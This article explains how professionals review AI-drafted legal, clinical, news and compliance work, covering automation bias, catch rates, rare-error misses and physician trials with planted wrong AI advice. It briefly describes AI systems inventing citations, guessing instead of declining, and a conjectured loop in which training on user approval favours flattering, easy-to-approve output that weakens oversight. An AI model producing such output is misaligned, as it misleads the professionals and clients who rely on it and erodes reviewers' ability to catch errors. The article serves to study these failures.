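# Human review of AI-drafted professional work: verification, final judgement and automation bias

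## What reviewing AI-drafted work involves

In human review of AI-drafted work, a professional reads text that an AI system has produced, corrects it where necessary and takes responsibility for it before anyone relies on it. Lawyers review briefs, physicians review clinical notes, editors review news copy and bank staff review reports on suspicious transactions. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from a very large body of writing and use them to generate new text. They write false statements in the same even tone as true ones. Law and professional rules generally hold the person or organisation that approves the text responsible for such errors, even if no one noticed them.

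Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system to draft a brief in a contract dispute. According to the draft, an appeal court ruled in 2019 that a claimant has six years to sue. The case is real, but the court set the limit at four years. The lawyer reads the brief twice, finds the argument clear, shortens one paragraph and signs. The firm can truthfully tell its client that a human reviewed the brief, even though nobody opened the ruling.

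The phrase "human review" covers three acts that this example shows to be distinct. *Verification* means checking a statement in a draft against a source other than the AI that wrote it, such as the ruling, the recording of a consultation, a reporter's interview notes or the account ledger. Asking the same AI system whether it is sure does not count, and neither does close reading, because a reader cannot tell from the draft alone that "six" should be "four". *Final judgement* is the decision that the work is fit to use, made by a responsible person with the power to change or reject it. Much of it concerns matters that no source can settle, such as whether an argument is worth making or whether a patient will understand a reply. The lawyer in the example did exercise some final judgement, but based it on a false premise. *Sign-off* is formal approval, which may or may not rest on verification,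 such as a signature, a click that closes a clinical note or an editor's release of a story.

In many offices, different people check the work and sign it off. A paralegal may verify every citation in a brief but have no say in whether the firm files it, while the partner who decides may never look at a source. A signature is therefore evidence of sign-off and little else. Evidence of checking has to come from a *verification record*, a document or log that shows who checked what, against what source and with what result. Some legal tests of human review require more than a signature.

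### What AI drafts and who answers for it

Recent surveys suggest that lawyers use AI heavily. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 respondents. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms reported using AI at least once a week, and document creation was among the top four uses. These figures include uses other than drafting. In Canada, 41% of the recent graduates who use AI in law-firm jobs use it to draft documents, according to Mach's *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026). The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) describes lawyers and staff using AI for a first pass at a document, or to summarize a file or a long email chain. The D.C. Bar advises that the lawyer remains responsible for reviewing and verifying the final output, however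 the work is done.

AI systems draft clinical notes for physicians from recordings of consultations, and they also draft replies to patients' online portal messages. The clinician who signs the note or sends the reply is accountable to the patient and the licensing body for its content.

AI-drafted work in newsrooms includes summaries, headlines, translations and short routine stories, such as those on company results. The publisher is legally liable for what it publishes, and the reporter and editor are accountable for it under the newsroom's own standards.

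Bank compliance staff review the alerts that monitoring software raises when a transaction looks unusual. AI systems now draft the alert narrative, a written account of what the customer did and why it is or is not suspicious. They also draft the longer report that the bank files with the authorities when suspicion remains. The bank is accountable to its regulator for both documents, usually through a designated compliance officer.

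### The origin of automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking and reasoning for oneself. The idea comes from aviation psychology, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots and students worked with automated aids. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, against the evidence of their own instruments. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. Mosier's group later defined automation bias as the errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

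Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a laboratory study that measured the benefits and harms of an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, compared with 2.44 for those with it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

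Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. The aid also introduced errors that the unaided group hardly made. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, describes the same combination in clinical software. Most studies found better performance with decision support, but the new errors that came with it often went unrecognised. The EU's AI Act now mentions automation bias by name in its oversight article, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns into a compliance checklist.

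Skitka's terms for two kinds of failure are still used. A *commission error* is acting on wrong AI output, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the AI did not raise it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, gives a clinical example of a commission error in which a physician follows a model's advice and starts antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection. With drafts, the errors are often more mundane, as in the invented cases below.

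| Reviewer | Commission error | Omission error |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Files a brief that relies on a case the AI system made up | Files a brief without noticing that a higher court has overruled its main authority, which the draft left out |
| Physician | Signs a note with a dose of 50 mg where the patient said 15 mg | Sends a drafted reply about a repeat prescription and misses the chest pain in the last line of the patient's message |
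| Journalist | Publishes a quotation that the speaker never uttered | Runs an AI summary of a study and never learns that the manufacturer paid for the research |
| Compliance analyst | Closes an alert because the narrative describes the transfers as wages, although the customer has no employees | Approves a narrative about one account and does not look for the linked account that it leaves out |

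The lawyer's made-up case and the journalist's made-up quotation are both *hallucinated citations*, which are references, quotations or sources that an AI system invented. This type of error has drawn much public attention.

### Complacency, and trust that is justified

*Complacency* is an older term from the same field, often used as a synonym for automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought the two lines of research together, tie it to monitoring, where an operator with several tasks at once stops watching the automated one and so detects its malfunctions less often than under manual control. An example is a compliance analyst who writes reports all day and no longer glances at the window where software is closing low-risk alerts. Automation bias concerns decisions that a person makes with the aid's output available, and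 it also appears when the person has no other tasks. The two overlap when a reviewer fails to check the output.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting available evidence. In the strong form, the person consults the evidence, sees that it conflicts with the output and follows the output anyway. The lawyer who never opened the ruling showed the weak form. The lawyer would have shown the strong form by opening it, reading "four years" and leaving "six" in the brief on the assumption that the AI system knew of some later change. A rule requiring reviewers to open the source therefore addresses only the weak form.

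Both forms of automation bias require that contradicting evidence was accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role calls for could have recognised it with reasonable effort. This condition excludes many review failures. If a hospital deletes the recording of a consultation before the physician sees the drafted note, and the physician cannot recall what the patient said about an allergy, signing the note may be a mistake, but it is not automation bias. Nor is it automation bias if an analyst misses evidence because their employer allows only twenty seconds per alert. Incentives can also lead people to defer to a tool without misplaced trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom had a low opinion of tools that predict reoffending but still preferred to use them because following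 the tool carried less personal risk.

On one account, relying on a tool that has proved reliable is not automation bias. Deference can be rational where a system reliably outperforms people at a task that they cannot check or that would take unreasonably long to check, provided that their reliance matches what the system can do in the case at hand. In one hypothetical example, a loan officer judges an applicant with irregular income creditworthy, though without much confidence, and then sees an AI score that marks the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain few such earners, but defers to the score because it has usually been right. That record does not justify trust in this case, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the score. Outside observers find it hard to distinguish justified reliance from automation bias, and researchers dispute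 whether trials in which physicians follow wrong AI advice show automation bias at all. Even well-founded trust in a drafting tool does not discharge a lawyer's professional duty to verify.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and catch rate

Two further terms describe what reviewers do, whatever their reasons. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI output that is right. A physician who rewrites accurate notes out of general suspicion is under-relying, loses the time the tool was meant to save and may add errors. Reviewers' stated opinions of a tool are a poor guide to either behaviour. Skitka's students estimated their aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still over-relied on it, following most of its wrong instructions.

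The *catch rate* is the share of erroneous drafts, or of errors, that a reviewer finds. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid caught about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one caught 97%. Those with the aid caught about 35% of its wrong instructions. Reports of a catch rate should specify whether it counts errors or drafts. If ten drafts contain two errors each and a reviewer finds one error in every draft, the catch rate is 50% by errors and 100% by drafts, though all ten drafts would still go out with a mistake. Reports should also include how much correct work the reviewer rejected, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect catch rate.

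The share of released work that is correct is a misleading substitute for the catch rate. If two drafts in a hundred contain an error and the reviewer signs them all unread, 98% of the output is correct but the catch rate is zero. In everyday work nobody knows how many errors there were to find, so the catch rate cannot be calculated directly. One way to measure it is with a *planted error*, a known error that someone adds to a draft and removes before the work is used.

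### Why fluent text is harder to check than an alarm

The aid in Skitka's simulation gave students short messages about one gauge or one point on a map. The students could check each message at a glance against an instrument on the same screen, but they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. A ten-page brief is harder to check because it may contain sixty statements of fact and law, with sources in a dozen places. Some drafting tools attach a link to each statement, which shortens the search, but the reviewer still has to open the link and check whether the passage supports the statement.

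Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A reviewer can check a false sentence against a source, but to find a missing fact, the reviewer has to start from the original material, such as the patient's message or the list of transactions, and work out what the draft should have contained.

Bhavisa Patel, a technology director at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, warns in LexisNexis' *Scaling up* against treating AI-generated work as reliable because it looks polished. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that fluent explanations make AI advice more credible to readers, and that because a model sounds the same on every subject, readers without their own checking procedure have few ways to judge its advice. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises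 the same concern about confident language and notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

Okumura's own experiment tested whether a draft's wording warns the reader when the evidence is weak. He gave four language models the same statistical correlations and varied the request. When the request was for academic scrutiny, 92 to 100% of the responses cautioned that the data could not establish a cause, compared with 7 to 18% when it was for practical recommendations. When asked to reconsider the practical answers in terms of cause and effect, the models restored the caution in most cases. The scenarios all concerned companies that had adopted generative AI, so the size of the drop in legal or clinical drafts is unknown. But professionals mostly make practical requests, and the result suggests that a draft may lack a caveat because of how someone worded the request,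 in which case a reviewer can infer little about the evidence from its absence.

How much any of this matters depends on how hard the draft is to check. Liu and Gao (2026) note in *Trusting the Tool*, summarising earlier research, that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Some statements in a draft are easy to check and others are hard. The lawyer with the six-year limit could check it in a few minutes by reading one ruling. No single document can confirm a sentence such as "courts have generally rejected this defence", and checking it properly means doing most of the research that the draft appeared to replace.

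## Why reviewers miss errors: attention, cost and rare mistakes

### Attention and trust

Checking an AI draft competes for attention with the rest of a professional's work. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and automation bias to this competition. People have limited attention, they argue, and withdraw it from whatever seems to need it least. Okumura, summarising their work, writes that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when their mental load is already high. A physician with thirty drafted notes to sign at the end of a clinic may skip the checks because the next patient comes first, without ever deciding to trust the software.

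Reviewers are more likely to miss an error when a tool is reliable, because checking rarely turns anything up and they become less careful. A physician who has checked two hundred notes and found them all accurate will tend to only glance at the next one.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that how closely they checked the agents' work depended on the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately checked less, while others did not notice at the time that they had stopped checking. Users could keep prompting, approving and asking for fixes while looking only at whether the final result worked, so a long session with a tool is poor evidence that anyone examined its output. These self-reports cannot show how many errors users missed.

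### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a related problem in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the *low-prevalence effect*. Making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30 and 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Expertise offers little protection, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, as well as in drivers watching for hazards.

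Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between conditions where targets were rare and conditions where about half the trials contained one. They measured *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person demands before reporting one. When targets were rare, sensitivity barely differed, but the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large shift towards reporting no target. In a law office, a reviewer who would look up an odd-looking case name in the database during a week full of errors might let it pass after fifty clean briefs.

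Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on lapses of attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering accounted for most misses of the rare targets. Both explanations may hold, since a reviewer could notice an odd case name and let it pass, or read it without taking it in. Incentives help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets carried a higher reward, but rarity affected performance more than reward did.

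How far this carries over to documents is uncertain. A knife is visible in an X-ray, but a wrong time limit looks just like a right one. The shift was also larger when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they had been right, and professionals who review drafts seldom find out. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect in many workplaces. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the bias reversed, and people began to count borderline items as targets once real ones became scarce. A reviewer who behaved that way would start flagging harmless phrasing. The smaller studies also reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect is real, but nobody can use it to predict how many errors a lawyer or physician will miss.

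### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose a firm produces 1,000 AI drafts a year and 4% of them contain an error. A reviewer who catches 70% of the 40 wrong drafts lets 12 through. The firm then switches to a tool that errs in only 1% of drafts, but the reviewer comes to trust it and the catch rate drops to 30%. Now 7 of the 10 wrong drafts get through. The number of wrong drafts has fallen by three quarters, but the number that reach clients has fallen by only about two fifths, and so has the harm if every error does the same damage.

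| Tool | Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 40 | 70% | 28 | 12 |
| Better tool, same vigilance | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Better tool, lower vigilance | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Moderately better tool, lower vigilance | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |

The last row is troubling because a tool that halves the error rate leaves clients worse off than before if vigilance falls to 30%. Clients would not be worse off with the tool that has a 1% error rate, since even a firm that stopped checking altogether would release only 10 wrong drafts.

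The drop from 70% to 30% is an assumption, and rarity alone probably would not produce it. Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion moved by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point difference in target frequency. If that slope also held at low error rates, a drop from 4% to 1% would move the criterion by less than 0.2 standard deviations. A drop as steep as the example's would need another cause, most plausibly that reviewers open fewer sources as they grow more confident in the tool.

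### How often current models are wrong

Errors are becoming rarer, though the figures depend heavily on what is counted. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The early versions gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the previous model, a reduction of about two thirds. A version from later the same day gave 2% and 9.4%, a reduction of nearly four fifths. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

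The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists rates of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at certain settings.

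A guessing rate of 59% is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the questions it failed. The share of all answers that are wrong indicates how many errors a reviewer has to find, and the guessing rate indicates how often a model that doesn't know the answer will guess instead of saying so. A reviewer will check the file if a draft has a gap or contains a remark that the model could not find a date, but a guessed date looks like any other and doesn't prompt a check.

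These tests measure factual recall, so a model that drafts a clinical note from a recording, or a brief from a case file, may do better or worse.

### When checking pays

Even an attentive reviewer has to decide how much to check a draft. In purely economic terms, a check is worth making when it costs less than the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause and the chance that the check finds it. With a 1% chance of an error, a loss of $20,000 and a catch rate of 70%, the check is worth up to $140. That pays for about 24 minutes of a lawyer's time at $349 an hour, the rate used in *Parthenon Law* (2026).

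The catch rate also affects this calculation. A reviewer who finds only 30% of errors should spend no more than $60 worth of time on the same draft, or about ten minutes. Reviewers who catch fewer errors therefore have reason to spend less time checking, which is likely to lower their catch rate further.

The answer also depends on who bears the loss. An associate with a billing target loses the half hour spent checking, while the client may bear most of the $20,000. Sanctions and malpractice claims shift part of that loss back to the lawyer. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because they would lose more by not checking. This is a convincing account of their incentive, but it overstates how consistently they check. Errors have reached courts even from firms as prominent as Sullivan & Cromwell,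 whose filing is discussed later with the court records.

Few reviewers could put real numbers into the rule. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the AI rules and guidance of New York's courts and bar associations and concludes that lawyers need evidence on the same three quantities: how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. Existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, but neglect severity and detection. Lawyers therefore have little data for applying the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI, which tells them to match verification to the tool and the task and lets them check less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

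The cost rule also does not excuse anyone from a duty. Under the model rule that New York judges may adopt, whoever signs a filing must ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, however much work the check takes. The cost rule is more useful for predicting where people will skimp on checking and for deciding where an extra hour of it would do the most good.

### The verification-value paradox

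If lawyers must verify everything, drafting with AI may save them nothing. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, makes this case for legal practice. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes the paper at length, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A generative model has no structural link to the facts, so some of its output will be false.
2. Its workings are opaque, so a lawyer cannot judge an answer by examining how the model reached it.
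3. Lawyers owe duties of honesty and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify the output by hand. Automated checking does not solve the problem, because it may suffer from the same two flaws.
4. The net value of the tool is the time and money it saves, less the cost of verification.
5. Greater efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify, because lawyers rely on the tool for more, and the more important the output, the more its accuracy matters.

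Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. In a shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

The premises about false output, opacity and professional duty are hard to dispute. Yuvaraj cites a finding that specialist legal tools produced false or inaccurate information in 17 to 33% of cases. That figure describes older products, but a lower rate would not remove the duty to check. The definition of net value is simple accounting. The claim that verification work grows along with efficiency is the weak point. The time needed to verify a draft depends on how many statements need checking and how long each one takes, and neither increases because a machine wrote the draft faster.

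In an example from Above the Law, an AI system does ten hours' worth of legal research and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which the article suggests could take eight hours or more. That is about 19 minutes per case, and the tool would save two hours at most. At five minutes per case, checking takes about two hours and the tool saves nearly eight. The tool saves no time once checking takes 24 minutes per case. A lawyer doing the research unaided would also have to read those cases, so part of the checking is not extra work created by using AI.

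A practising lawyer argues this last point further in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), saying that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, even with verification. The lawyer also objects that Yuvaraj has no studies timing lawyers at work, but offers none either. A commenter on the article replies that made-up cases create a burden that textbooks and citators do not, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a judgment that does not exist. The commenter adds that verification has to cover what the AI left out.

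The remark about omissions is the stronger of the two. Williams points out that checking a citation is a well-defined task with adequate software support, so exposing a made-up case need not take long. But finding an omitted authority means redoing the research, and here Yuvaraj is right that verification takes about as much effort as the work it was meant to replace. This is less true where checking is much quicker than writing. For example, a chronology of a dispute with a page reference for every entry may take two days to compile and two hours to check.

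*Parthenon Law* describes a system of AI agents that handles a legal matter for $0.81 in computing costs, compared with an estimated $4,399 for a human lawyer. The human figure is based on assumed hours and an hourly rate, and no lawyers worked the same matters under controlled conditions. The system is not accurate enough to work unsupervised, so nearly all the cost of using it is in review. At $349 an hour, $4,399 pays for about twelve and a half hours of a lawyer's time. Reviewing and correcting the draft would have to take about that long to cancel the saving, which may happen with a novel point of law but probably does not with a standard lease.

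### Why a second reviewer may add little

Many firms add a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed. In the earlier example with the original tool, 12 wrong drafts get past the first reviewer. A second reviewer who works independently and also catches 70% of wrong drafts would find about 8 of these and miss about 4.

Now suppose the second reviewer is a partner who knows that a careful associate has already been through every draft, so the partner opens the sources for only one draft in ten. The partner finds about one of the 12 (12 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.84), and the other 11 go out with both reviewers' approval.

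Adding the partner's review can let more errors through. If the associate relaxes because the partner will look at everything, and catches 50% of the wrong drafts instead of 70%, then 20 wrong drafts reach the partner, who finds one or two. About 19 get through, which is more than the associate would have missed working alone.

Two reviewers can also miss the same errors without trusting each other. The 12 drafts are the ones from the original 40 whose errors a competent reader has already overlooked, so they are not a random selection. Perhaps 8 of them leave out a fact that appears only in the client's file, which neither reviewer has. The second reviewer can then find errors only in the other 4 drafts, catches about 3, and lets 9 through. Giving the second reviewer the file would help much more than a more diligent second reading.

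Research on visual search offers some indirect evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to make people miss fewer rare targets. Having two people search together did not raise detection. Detection rose only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and this also increased false alarms. Two people looking at one screen differ from an associate and a partner reading in turn, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simply multiplying catch rates.

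### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Reviewing AI work may itself reduce the reviewer's skill, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It concerns AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little human direction.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare failure that requires them to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because they produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users lose the practice in the underlying task and the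 awareness of the agent's actions that they need to recognise a mistake.

Parts of this have reasonable support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking extended use of automation to weaker vigilance and lost skill, and researchers have now measured skill loss among clinicians, as discussed later with the evidence from everyday use. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced software developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines such shortcuts as ways developers handle competing demands when overseeing agents. On that reading, someone who takes a shortcut may have lost no skill and may be making sensible use of limited time.

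Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those findings concern writing rather than reviewing, and connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches. They also cite developers' complaints that supervision is tedious. To show that overseeing AI itself makes people worse at catching errors, researchers would have to test reviewers on planted errors at intervals over months and compare them with similar professionals who did not use the tool.

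The paper's most far-reaching claim is a conjecture about a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review harder still. A drafting tool could enter such a loop if its vendor counted every note signed without edits as a success. There is evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, which is one part of the loop, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop.

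Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. This reply has less force for much AI-drafted work. A lawyer can check a draft brief against the sources before using it, much as a user can evaluate search results. The reply is stronger when an agent selects the documents, researches the law and writes the brief in one run, and the lawyer sees only the finished text.

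## Trials with physicians given wrong AI advice

The catch rates in the arithmetic above were assumptions. Medical researchers have measured how physicians respond to wrong AI advice by giving them cases with known diagnoses, along with AI advice that is wrong in some cases, and scoring their answers. In most of these trials, physicians consider the advice while still working out a diagnosis, which is a different task from reviewing a finished draft. The closest to draft review is a simulation that used AI-drafted replies to patients.

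### Flawed advice to physicians with AI training

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong advice misleads people trained to be wary of it. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and later appeared in NEJM AI. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six *vignettes*, short written descriptions of patients. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

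The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

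A second measure scored only each physician's top-ranked diagnosis. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none. The average scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who did not consult the model. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% in each group consulted it.

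Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares good advice with bad and does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Even the tampered tool helped if similar physicians would have scored 65% on their own, but it hurt if they would have scored 80%. All the physicians had also received 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that the training did not fully protect them from flawed advice, but not whether it helped.

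Errors were also far more common in the trial, at half the cases, than in ordinary use. With a tool that is wrong in one case in a hundred, a loss of 28 points per wrong case would lower the average score by only about 0.3 points. The loss per wrong case might be larger in a clinic, where physicians get used to sound advice, or smaller if they have more time to think. Qazi and colleagues later tested accuracy cues as a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

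### Whether the source of the error matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician given a wrong diagnosis by a respected consultant will probably do worse too, and nobody would call that automation bias. On this view, the trial in Pakistan measured how misinformation affects diagnosis, and its title attributes the effect to automation even though it may have little to do with machines.

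One more trial arm would settle the dispute. Physicians in it would receive the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believe a colleague had written them. If scores fell further among physicians who believed the recommendations came from an AI system, the difference would be the part of the effect due to automation. Testing whether flawed advice from either source is worse than none would also require a group that received no advice.

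In *Do as AI say*, an older experiment with a similar design, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were accurate and two were inaccurate. Human experts had written them all, but half the physicians believed that theirs came from an AI system and the rest that theirs came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate suggestions lowered diagnostic accuracy sharply, and the supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI system had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. As with Skitka's students, their opinions of the tool did not predict their behaviour.

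This result supports the objection but does not settle it for language models. The suggestions in the experiment were short, while a language model can write a page of fluent argument for its answer. Gaube and colleagues also point out that physicians usually examine a case before asking a colleague, whereas software can show them its diagnosis first. Even if a colleague's errors are equally persuasive, physicians may see the software's errors at a point when they are easier to influence.

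Whether physicians trust AI too much or would follow any ready-made answer, including a colleague's, makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for the choice of remedy. Warnings about AI should help if the problem is too much trust in machines. If people tend to follow any answer they are given, such warnings don't address the cause, and it would make more sense to have physicians record their own view before they see the suggestion.

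### Wrong advice compared with no advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was for several years the standard reference on this subject. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and a purported AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The system was a simulation, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, and it erred far more often than a usable product would. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI, a gap the trial in Pakistan shares.

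Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues have since made that comparison with a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the pilot study, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI tool marking suspicious areas. The test set included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less at these images when using the tool.

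These are omission errors, and they were worse than the commission errors in the same study. When the tool marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, the readers did not raise more false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison is fair because the same people read the same images both times.

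Trials that let a language model make its own mistakes need an unaided group even more, because the physician may well get wrong the same cases as the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only about half, so the rest served as the unaided comparison. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error 57% of the time if the suggestion was displayed, and still 40% of the time if it was not.

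The second figure shows that not all of the 57% can be attributed to over-reliance. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the physician's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62% to 75%. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, but the full data are public.

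Another simulation, with 223 health professionals, did find lower accuracy with wrong AI advice than without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Wrong advice is therefore probably worse than none, but the difference is smaller than comparing wrong advice with good advice would suggest.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues published the simulation closest to everyday review work in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth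 offered general remarks about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

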